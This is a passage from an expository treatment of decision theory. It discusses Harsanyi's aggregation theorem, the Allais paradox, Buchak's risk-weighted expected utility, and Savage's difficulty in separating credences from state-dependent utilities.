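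The Pareto principle is also open to doubt. Suppose the charity might be able to afford both operations. One lottery gives an even chance that both people are treated or neither is. Another gives an even chance that only Ann is treated or only Ben is. Each person has a 50% chance of treatment in both lotteries, so the principle implies that the lotteries are equally good. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first lottery, because Ann and Ben are sure to get the same outcome.

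### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen argued that the theorem would not establish utilitarianism even if all its assumptions were true. It shows that overall goodness is a sum of VNM utilities, but utilitarians add up welfare, and the theorem does not connect the two. John Weymark developed the objection in a 1991 chapter, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

To illustrate the objection, suppose that welfare runs from 0 to 100 and that each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare, so that welfare of 0, 25 and 100 gives utilities of 0, 5 and 10. If two people have equal weight, overall utility is 10 when each has welfare of 25, and also when one has 100 and the other has 0. The two outcomes are therefore equally good overall, although total welfare is 50 in the first and 100 in the second.

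All of Harsanyi's assumptions hold in this example, but the ranking fits prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. We can therefore describe the same preferences and overall ranking in two ways, by adding up welfare or by adding up its square roots.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen regarded even the more informative of Harsanyi's two theorems on the subject as "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without much examination, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

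Sen had asked whether VNM utilities are welfare, and Harsanyi's reply did not address that question. Harsanyi complained that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

### Replies to the objection

Harsanyi's theorem suggests a better reply. In the example, welfare of 25 for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of 100 or nothing, so it counts half as much as 100 when we weigh gambles. It also counts half as much when we weigh people against each other, because two people with 25 each balance one person with 100 and another with nothing. If the amount of good in an outcome is how much it counts when we weigh it against other things, the utilities in the example are right, and the welfare figures are wrong because they imply that 25 is only a quarter as good as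 100.

Broome's *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992) defends Bernoulli's hypothesis by linking different kinds of weighing in this way. A prioritarian can answer that 25 counts for half because it is a quarter as good and goes to someone badly off. But the theorem then requires the same adjustment in a gamble that affects only one person, with nobody else to take priority over. A prioritarian who finds this coincidence hard to believe can give up the Pareto principle, which people who care about equality already have reason to reject.

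Greaves replies that Sen and Weymark's question has a substantive answer only if "well-being" already referred to some other scale. If the word was indeterminate, Harsanyi was free to make it precise, as physicists did with "mass". Relativity theory contains two quantities that each fit part of what Newton's followers said about mass, and textbook writers choose one of them. Greaves makes the same reply to economists, including Fleurbaey and Mongin, who add a separate scale of well-being to the theorem and then adopt axioms that make it match VNM utility. She argues that the extra scale is only uninterpreted mathematics until somebody explains what fixes it.

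Greaves is tentative about what "well-being" meant. Weymark has not entirely given up the objection. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse have identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal is an adequate ethical justification.

### Do gambles and direct judgements give the same scale?

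We can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one outcome to another and compare their answers with utilities inferred from their choices among gambles. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, did this with 50 French students and excluded three for erratic answers. The amounts were in francs, each worth about 17 US cents.

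They first found the amount of money that made two gambles equally attractive for each student. One gave a one-third chance of that amount and otherwise 1,000 francs. The other gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The average answer was 8,048 francs. Each student's answer then replaced the 5,000 francs, and the researchers repeated the question until they had six steps, ending at an average of 26,810 francs. Each step compensates for the same loss, a two-thirds chance of getting 1,000 francs less, so each adds the same utility. The method works even if people distort probabilities, because the probabilities never change.

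The researchers then asked the students for direct judgements, with no gambles. The students had to name an amount that would be as strong an improvement on 8,048 francs as 8,048 was on 5,000. Continuing in this way, they reached an average of 30,161 francs after six steps. This is higher than 26,810, but neither this difference nor any of the earlier ones was statistically significant (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211).

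A further test with 34 of the students counted against expected utility theory. Each student named the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their top amount and otherwise 5,000 francs. Under the theory, this sure amount should be two-thirds of the way up the utility scale, at the fourth step, which averaged 18,023 francs. The students' average answer was 13,329 francs. When the chance of the top amount was one-third instead, their answers fitted the earlier scale.

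Abdellaoui and colleagues explained the mismatch with prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose. In this theory, people transform probabilities before using them to weight outcomes. Other experiments had found that people treat a two-thirds chance roughly as if it were 0.51 and a one-third chance almost correctly. After the utilities were corrected for this distortion, all four sets agreed.

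The result supports a connection between choices under risk and judgements of value, but it doesn't confirm Bernoulli's hypothesis. The students' answers violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so no single VNM utility function fitted the answers. The researchers obtained the utilities that matched direct judgement by first attributing part of the students' caution to how they treated probabilities.

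The agreement is also weaker than it looks. Both scales used the same first step, and at all five later steps the direct judgements gave a higher average. The researchers compared group averages, the large sums were hypothetical, and the analysis of individual students found nothing significant. They also point out that the repeated questions about gambles may lead people to compare strengths of preference, in which case we would expect the two methods to agree.

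Other studies they cite have mixed results. Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) found a similar match for time spent suffering from migraine, again after correcting for prospect theory. McCord and de Neufville (1983) found that different ways of inferring utility from gambles gave results that differed from one another as much as they differed from direct judgement.

### Experienced utility

A strong preference for something is still different from a good experience of it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or painful the outcome is. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility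 for him despite very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people remember an episode by averaging its worst moment with its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), when people predict how they will feel, they also underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are currently thinking about.

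If the goodness of such episodes lies in how they feel, people's preferences can rank them in the wrong order, and utilities based on those preferences cannot measure how good they are. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure welfare from choices, but less serious for Broome and Greaves, who start from a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for people. But then we can't find the utilities by watching people choose, and being able to do so was much of the theory's original appeal.

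Kahneman and colleagues also describe a way to measure amounts of pleasure without using gambles. They assume that adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its value, that more pleasure at any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. These assumptions imply that the total value is the sum over time of the value of each moment. If one hour of one pleasure is as good as two hours of another, the first is twice as valuable at each moment.

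This gives critics of Bernoulli's hypothesis a definite rival scale, at least for pleasure and pain. On this scale, two hours of a steady pleasure contain twice as much good as one hour, and it is a real question whether one hour for sure is better than an even chance of two hours or none. Greaves could reply that "well-being" is indeterminate between the two scales, so Harsanyi was still free to choose the one based on risk, but critics would then be equally free to choose the other.

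Broome's approach gives a reason to think that the scales of utility and goodness agree. If a coin toss decides whether two hours are both pleasant or neither is, each hour has a 50% chance of being pleasant. Each hour has the same chance if the toss instead decides which one of the two will be pleasant, but then there is always exactly one pleasant hour. If only the prospects for each time matter, the two arrangements are equally good, so one pleasant hour for certain is as good as an even chance of two or none. Someone who wants to avoid the risk of having no pleasant hours will deny that only the prospects for each time matter.

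### Neutrality towards risk in goodness

If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, an agent whose VNM utilities come from a ranking by goodness is neutral towards risk in goodness. It can still be cautious about money, because an extra dollar does less good the richer one is, but it has no further reason to prefer the safer option. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone don't require this neutrality. Tom, who gambled cautiously with his lifespan although he thought every added decade equally good, obeys all four of them. The hypothesis excludes such an agent only by adding a claim about what amounts of goodness are.

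In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood makes the neutral attitude part of rationality by defining rational choices as those that maximise the expectation of a certain kind of goodness. He rejects the view that they maximise a measure of the agent's preferences. His definition requires goodness to come in amounts, which cannot be derived from the agent's own preferences.

In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian argue for neutrality about the number of lives saved. They compare saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which saves ten on average. One of their arguments combines moderate gambles into a less likely one. Suppose you prefer an even chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. You should then prefer a 25% chance of saving 15 to saving one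 for certain, and further steps lead to still lower probabilities. The reasoning is valid given independence, but it persuades only people who accept every step. An agent that maximises the expected square root of lives saved accepts the first gamble, because half of √5 is about 1.12, which is more than 1. It refuses the second, because half of √15 is about 1.94, which is less than √5, or about 2.24.

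Another of their arguments doesn't need those steps. A pirate captain will save all 1,000 people stranded on an island if he draws ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. No individual should care which ball gets them rescued, so he could instead assign ten people to each ball and save the ten whose ball he draws. Everyone still has a 1% chance of rescue, but exactly ten people will be saved, which is clearly better than saving one. The argument relies on the same Pareto principle as Harsanyi's theorem: since the two arrangements are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Someone who thinks the first arrangement is worse because it has a 99% chance of saving no one must reject that principle, even though none of the 1,000 people has a self-interested reason to prefer the second.

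## The view that attitude to risk is a third factor

In expected utility theory, an agent can express caution only through its utilities. Some economists and philosophers object that a rational agent may also care how value is spread across the possible outcomes, including how bad the worst one is and how likely a better one is. On this view, the worth of a chance at a prize depends on the agent's attitude to risk, and not only on the prize's probability multiplied by its value.

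### Allais's two choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known argument for this view in 1953. He described two choices with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, put the smaller prize at about $3.25 million in today's money. Later versions often use $1 million and $5 million. We can picture the options as bets on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

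| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, while B might leave them with nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

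No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, they require:

A over B: u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), so 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).

D over C: 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

These contradict each other. The table shows that the choices violate the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under the axiom, tickets 12–100 cannot affect either choice, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

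From the late 1970s, decision theorists mostly used the example as evidence that expected utility theory poorly describes how people choose. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais instead intended it as an argument about what it is rational to choose, and reconstructs that argument from Allais's scattered remarks.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin raises a separate difficulty. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Suppose someone would do so however rich or poor they were. If they maximise expected utility, and extra money never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars, which hardly anyone would do. This is because refusing the small bet means that the next $110 adds less utility than the last $100 did, so the value of an extra dollar must fall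 by more than 9% over a range of $210. If this happens at every level of wealth, the falls compound so quickly that no fortune adds enough utility to make up for losing $1,000.

### Weighting each gain by the chance of getting it

One simple way to include an attitude to risk would be to transform each probability, for example by squaring it, before multiplying it by a utility. This gives absurd results. If an agent values every dollar equally, a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $101 scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, while a certain $100 scores 100. The agent would prefer the certain $100, although the gamble can't pay less and might pay more.

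Rank-dependent theories, which economists began to develop around the 1980s, avoid this by putting the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. They start from the worst utility and add each further gain, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much:

V = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and w turns that probability into a weight. If w squares probabilities, the gamble on $100 or $101 scores 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25, which is more than the certain $100, as it should be. If w leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

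The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this formula into a theory of rational choice, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. She writes the weight as r(p), where p is the probability and r is the agent's risk function. The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the mathematics is the same as in John Quiggin's 1982 theory, but that Quiggin meant his theory as a description of behaviour. Buchak also applies r to the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, while Quiggin took the probabilities as given.

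Suppose that r(p) = p². For an agent that values every dollar equally, an even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. A gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼ guarantees $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of $2 beyond that. It is worth 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = $1.375, compared with an average payment of $2.

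For the agent with r(p) = p², a 1% chance of 100 units of utility, with 0 otherwise, scores 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, while a sure unit scores 1. Both have an expected utility of 1. The prize would have to be 10,000 units for this agent to find the 1% chance as good as the sure unit. Doubling the prize doubles the score of such a gamble, but doubling the chance quadruples it, so probability and size of value are no longer interchangeable. This agent still gives some weight to every possible prize, unlike one that ignores very small probabilities.

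The same risk function can produce Allais's pattern. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers A. C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so it prefers D. The pattern arises because a percentage point of probability adds more to the score near certainty than at low probabilities. Raising the chance of $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. The pattern also depends on the utilities. With this risk function, an agent that found $5 million five times as good as $1 million would choose B over A.

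A risk function that gets steeper as the probability rises represents caution, because the agent gives more weight to a given increase in probability when the probability is already high. Such a function can also account for Rabin's bets. If r(½) = 0.47 and every dollar is worth the same to the agent, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −$1.30, so the agent refuses it. An even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200 is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200 = $34, so the agent accepts it.

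Buchak's theory can also distinguish Maya from Tom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's could not. The two had the same preferences among lotteries over how long they would live, although Tom thought that every added decade was worth 25 points and Maya thought that later decades were worth less. Suppose Tom's caution instead comes from a risk function with r(½) = 0.25. He is still indifferent between 10 certain years and an even chance of 40 years or death, because both score 25. But an even chance of 10 or 40 years now scores 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75, so he prefers 20 certain years, which score 50, whereas Maya is indifferent between those two options.

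On Buchak's account, an agent makes three separate judgements: how much it values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far it will give up a secure minimum for a chance of something better. The risk function represents the third. An agent can believe that a coin is fair and still give the better result a weight of only 0.25, so the risk function doesn't represent pessimism about the probabilities. Buchak holds that it describes how the agent pursues what it desires, and denies that it is itself a desire for less risk. If utility measures goodness, accepting this account means rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis that lotteries are ranked by their expected goodness.

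Buchak's own representation theorem derives a utility function, a credence function and a risk function from an agent's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it replaces independence with weaker conditions. One of them requires that shared results not affect the agent's preferences, but only when the possible events are in the same order from worst to best under each option being compared. Allais's options do not share an order, because ticket 1 is the only bad ticket in B, while the bad tickets in C are 12–100.

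*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) mentions the worry that, under any such theory, the agent's preferences no longer match its estimates of how valuable its options are. Buchak would reply that a gamble's score measures how well it serves the agent's aims as a whole, rather than estimating how the gamble will turn out.

### How people choose and how they ought to choose

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and adopted the rank-dependent formula in their 1992 version. Their theory describes how people choose and does not imply that those choices are rational, whereas Buchak's claim is about rationality. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak agrees that an agent who maximises expected utility is rational, but denies that every rational agent has to do so. Experiments can therefore support or refute Kahneman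 and Tversky's theory directly, but they bear on Buchak's only indirectly, by showing whether people who understand a choice still want to make it in Allais's way.

Allais thought the pattern depended on very large prizes. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 955 students in Nairobi, 636 of whom chose for real money. Each of these 636 made one choice, either between options like A and B or between options like C and D. Expected utility theory predicts that the safer options, A and C, will be equally popular. With prizes of 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, 14.8% chose A and 5.1% chose C. With prizes 100 times larger, the biggest worth about four or five months' income, 56.0% chose A and 31.8% chose C. Higher stakes therefore made people depart further from expected utility, as the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 24. Another 159 students answered both questions about the large prizes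 as imaginary choices. Of these, 38.4% chose A and D, and 7.5% made the opposite violation, B and C.

Other experiments have found the pattern less reliable. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it fragile. It is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse, with more people choosing B and C, when the risky option shifts equal amounts of probability to the top prize and to winning nothing. In a manuscript version with 9,152 pairs of answers, they also found that describing the options as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raised the share of people choosing A and D by an average of 13.5 percentage points.

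Two of the experiments in their data, both by John Conlisk (1989), show how much the description of the lotteries can affect people's choices. Of 236 people who saw the usual lists, 43.6% chose A and D and 6.8% chose B and C. When Conlisk presented the lotteries in three steps to 212 people, the figures were 10.8% and 17.0%. Many people may make Allais's choices only because the lists make it hard to see what the options have in common. If so, their choices are weak evidence that independence is wrong.

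The reversed pattern is also evidence that a cautious risk function doesn't describe people in general. If r gets steeper as the probability rises, a percentage point near certainty always has at least as much weight as one lower down, so an agent that chooses B over A will never choose C over D. Explaining why some people make both choices requires a risk function of another shape, or a different explanation altogether.

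Kahneman and Tversky's original questions have given steadier results. When 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of them, the majority chose the same way as in 1979 on 15 of the 16 questions that had shown a clear preference then. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than the originals. Some of these questions test whether people give small probabilities too much weight, and the answers again suggested that they do. The function r(p) = p² does the opposite, giving a 1% chance a weight of only 0.01%. Buchak's theory allows either attitude, but we can't treat r(p) = p² as a summary of how people behave.

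### Regret and unfairness as parts of an outcome

Defenders of expected utility can reply that Allais's description of the outcomes leaves out regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million dollars and ended with nothing, and may regret it bitterly. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 has less to regret, because they were likely to get nothing whichever option they chose. If "nothing, with bitter regret" is a separate outcome with a lower utility than nothing alone, choosing A and D no longer violates independence.

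The regret may have to be enormous, however. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A scores 1 and B without regret scores 0.89 + 0.20 = 1.09. For A to be better, a 1% chance of regret has to bring B's score below 1, so "nothing, with bitter regret" must have a utility below −9. The regret must be more than nine times as bad as winning a million dollars is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a utility below −1 for the regret outcome is enough.

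In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz considers a person near the end of life whose children will receive the money and never learn how the choice was made. Nobody will feel regret, but this person may still prefer A and D. Schwarz suggests including the risk in the outcome, as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk". Pettigrew (2020) uses the same general strategy in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, and argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.

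Buchak objects that treating a risky $100 as a different outcome from a safe $100 can misstate the agent's reasons. Her character Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. He wants only money, and is cautious in how he pursues it. Treating the two outcomes as different gives him a second desire that he may not have. Someone who thinks that utilities only summarise preferences won't be persuaded, because on that view no fact about Bob's desires makes one description right and the other wrong.

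Redescription also has a drawback that Schwarz acknowledges. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction needs lotteries that mix any outcomes in any proportions. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat for two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Her preference makes sense if "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is better than "Ben gets the treat because she picked him". But the axioms then require her to rank a lottery between "Abbie gets it because she was picked" and "Ben gets it because he was picked", which is impossible because a lottery awards the treat by chance. Completeness, the axiom that she can compare any two lotteries, becomes implausible if some of them are impossible, and without it the theorem no longer supplies the utilities.

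Buchak's theory can't explain the mother's preference without redescription either. A risk-weighted score never exceeds the utility of the gamble's best outcome, so a coin toss between two plain outcomes can't be better than both. If fairness matters, it has to be part of the outcomes in Buchak's theory too. She therefore needs a reason to include fairness in the outcomes but not risk. Her reason is that people want fairness for its own sake, while Bob only wants money.

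In 2017, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued that fuller descriptions cause Buchak another problem. A million dollars is only part of an outcome, because its owner's life may still go well or badly. If we replace each of Allais's prizes with a range of possible lives, A is no longer certain to end well, and it becomes doubtful that her formula still favours A over B.

### Paying to restrict later choices

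The usual argument for independence is that an agent who violates it can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it needed to be. For example, suppose the agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 holds one of the 100 tickets but doesn't know which. Tickets 12–100 pay $1 million. If the ticket is one of the first 11, the agent will learn this and can then choose between $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Before the agent learns anything about its ticket, a dealer offers to exchange it for a certain $1 million, for a fee that reduces the agent's utility by 0.005.

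A sensible agent first works out what it would do later. At the second choice, $1 million would score 1 and the gamble would score (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it would gamble. Refusing the dealer's offer therefore amounts to choosing B, which scores 0.9901. Accepting the offer scores 0.995, so the agent pays the fee. But it could have got $1 million on every ticket without the fee by refusing the offer and then taking the $1 million at the second choice.

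An agent that obeys independence avoids this loss. If it prefers A to B before the draw, it also prefers the $1 million to the gamble afterwards, so it has no reason to pay the dealer. Schwarz notes that similar arguments apply to almost every violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Defenders of other theories can deny that their agents would behave like this, or accept that they would and deny that it is irrational. A person could keep to a plan made before the draw, taking the $1 million even though the gamble looks better by then. This avoids the fee, but the person has to let the decision depend on 89 tickets that can no longer be drawn. Buchak can also defend paying the dealer. Before the draw, the agent compares a certain fortune with one that has a small chance of disappearing, but after it the gambles are different and certainty is worth less. Someone who expects to disagree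 with their own later choice has a reason to pay to prevent it, as people do when they lock up their savings.

The loss is also limited. The dealer can charge this agent up to 0.0099 units, but once the agent has the certain sum, it won't pay to return to its starting position. An agent whose preferences form a cycle might pay for the same swaps repeatedly.

The same numbers imply that the agent would give up some value to avoid free information. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, it can find out whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it chooses without looking, it takes A and scores 1. If it looks and the ticket is one of the first 11, it will prefer B, and if the ticket is one of the other 89, both options give the same outcome. Looking therefore gives it the prospects of B, which score 0.9901. It will refuse to look, and would accept a loss of up to 0.0099 units to avoid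 finding out. An expected-utility maximiser never has reason to do this when the information affects only its choice, because choosing the best option for each thing it might learn is, on average, at least as good as choosing without it.

Buchak accepts this consequence in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that declining free evidence can be rational, because evidence sometimes leads an agent to a choice that turns out badly. Here, looking brings a 1% chance of ending with nothing, and a cautious agent gives that chance a lot of weight. Her reply is consistent, but it means that the agent is protecting itself from a decision it would make with more knowledge, not from false information. Those who find this unacceptable can say that wanting both A and D involves at least one mistake, even for someone who understands Allais's four options and sees what they have in common.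 Otherwise they have to include the person's caution in the outcomes, and then the theorem may no longer be able to measure the utilities.

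## The view that choices fix only probability times utility

In von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the description of each lottery includes its probabilities. Choices outside settings like casinos rarely come with stated probabilities, so anyone who wants to know what an agent believes must either ask or infer its credences from its choices. Economists usually prefer to infer them, partly because this identifies the beliefs the agent is ready to act on.

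A choice depends on the credence in each result multiplied by the result's utility, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Some decision theorists conclude that choices fix only these products. On this view, many different pairs of credences and utilities fit everything the agent would ever choose, and we have no reason from those choices to call any one pair the agent's real beliefs and values.

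### How Savage inferred credences from bets

Leonard Savage published the standard method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an act assigns a prize to every possible state of the world, exactly one of which is actual. For example, leaving the umbrella at home gives "wet" if it rains and "dry and free" if it doesn't. The agent ranks acts without being told how probable the states are.

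Suppose an agent would rather have $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it snows. If the agent wants the money equally in either case, it must think rain more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, we can offer bets on three coin tosses, which have eight possible sequences, and check that the agent is equally willing to bet on each sequence. If the agent prefers betting on rain to betting on any five of the sequences, but prefers betting on any six to betting on rain, its credence in rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow the range. One of Savage's axioms ensures that we can divide the possibilities finely enough to do this.

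Three other axioms make the method consistent:

- The sure-thing principle is Savage's counterpart of independence. If two acts give the same prizes in some states, those prizes don't affect the preference between the acts.
- The agent ranks prizes in the same order whatever happens. If it prefers $100 to $50, it also prefers $100 if it rains to $50 if it rains, unless it doesn't care at all what it gets in the rain.
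- The size of the stake doesn't matter. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on snow for $100, it would also rather bet on rain for $10.

Savage proved that any agent that obeys all his axioms ranks acts by the sum of p(s)u(x) over all states s, where p(s) is the agent's credence in s, u is a utility function, and x is the prize the act gives in s. Exactly one set of credences p fits the agent's ranking in this way, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

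The credences are unique only if the utility of a prize is the same in every state, as it is in this formula. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so someone who would rather win an umbrella if it rains than if it stays dry may still think rain is unlikely.

### The same choices with different credences

We can allow for such cases by writing the utility of prize x in state s as u(s, x). This is a state-dependent utility. For any other credences q that are above zero wherever p is,

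Σ p(s)u(s, x) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(s, x).

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, with credences q and the utility in each state s multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Both descriptions give every act the same score, so they predict the same choices.

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair and values prizes equally whether the coin lands heads or tails. We can describe the same agent as having credence 3/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails if we multiply its utilities by 2/3 on heads and by 2 on tails.

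| Bet | Original utilities (heads, tails) | Score with 1/2 and 1/2 | Rescaled utilities (heads, tails) | Score with 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0 | 4.5 | 6, 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 20 | 5 |
| C | 6, 6 | 6 | 4, 12 | 6 |

In the new description, the agent expects heads but values every prize three times as much if the coin lands tails. No bet on the coin can show which description is right.

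Choices made after new evidence don't distinguish the two agents either. Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that the coin landed heads. By Bayes's rule, the first agent's credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 0.8, and the second's rises from 3/4 to about 0.92. The first agent now gives a prize on heads four times the weight of the same prize on tails. The second has credences in the ratio 12 to 1 but values prizes on tails three times as much as prizes on heads, so its weights are also in the ratio 4 to 1.

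Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that Savage's axioms don't exclude these alternatives. The axioms require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change that order. We could describe all agents who obey the axioms as having the same credences and attribute every difference in their behaviour to their utilities.

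We can't even tell from an agent's choices whether it gives a state zero credence. If the agent never cares what it gets in some state, it may be certain that the state won't occur, or it may think the state quite likely but expect all prizes to be equally worthless there. We can infer only that the agent's credence is above zero for any state that affects its choices.

Choices leave an agent's beliefs almost entirely open, but they reveal much more about its utilities. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number, so it preserves the ratios of utility differences within that state. If the utility of $40 is six-tenths of the way from that of nothing to that of $100 when the coin lands heads, it stays there after any rescaling, and the agent is equally cautious about money. Rescaling changes only how utilities on heads compare with utilities on tails. Choices don't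 settle that comparison, just as they don't settle how Alice's utilities compare with Bob's. Baccelli observes that most decision theorists want nothing more from a measure of utility than the ratios within a state, so choices largely identify what an agent wants.

Savage's theorem guarantees that there is a description of the agent that keeps the value of prizes constant. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), choices can show only that such a description exists, and showing that it is the agent's actual one requires other data.

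Knowing the probabilities of some events doesn't solve the problem for the others. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved a version of Savage's theorem in which the prizes are lotteries with given probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. The roulette probabilities are fixed, but we can still change the credences in the states and rescale the utilities in each state so that the product of credence and utility stays the same.

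Baccelli adds that credences and utilities could also vary with the act the agent chooses. Suppose a manager values a bonus for a profitable year as much as 5 units for certain. She may value the bonus at 10 units and think profit has an even chance. Or she may value it at 10 units but expect it to make her work harder, raising the chance of profit to 3/4. If the extra effort lowers her utility by 2.5 units, this also gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. If the two effects offset each other for every act, she will choose like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who can't influence events.

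### Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation

Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. It was published in 1987 as an appendix to a paper by the economist Jacques Drèze, who had seen the same problem in 1961. In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we offer him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

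Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that he would carry on without her but enjoy everything half as much. A dollar if she survives then has a weight of 1/2 in his choices, and a dollar if she dies has a weight of 1/4. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Savage's method assigns him a credence of 2/3 in her survival. If Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife relies on this figure to decide whether to have the operation, she will think he rates her chances higher than he does, because the figure also reflects how much less he would enjoy money after her death.

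If her death would devastate him so much that money no longer mattered to him, he would never give up anything for a bet that pays only if she dies. Savage's method would then imply that he is certain she will survive. These choices also satisfy the axioms.

Other reactions violate the axioms, so his choices would at least show that there is a problem. Suppose losing her would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would have utility √x if she died but x if she lived. Compare a bet on her death with a bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he prefers the bet on the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. His bets therefore don't rank the two events consistently by likelihood, although his credences never changed. If her death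 would instead make him renounce the world and regard money as a burden, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

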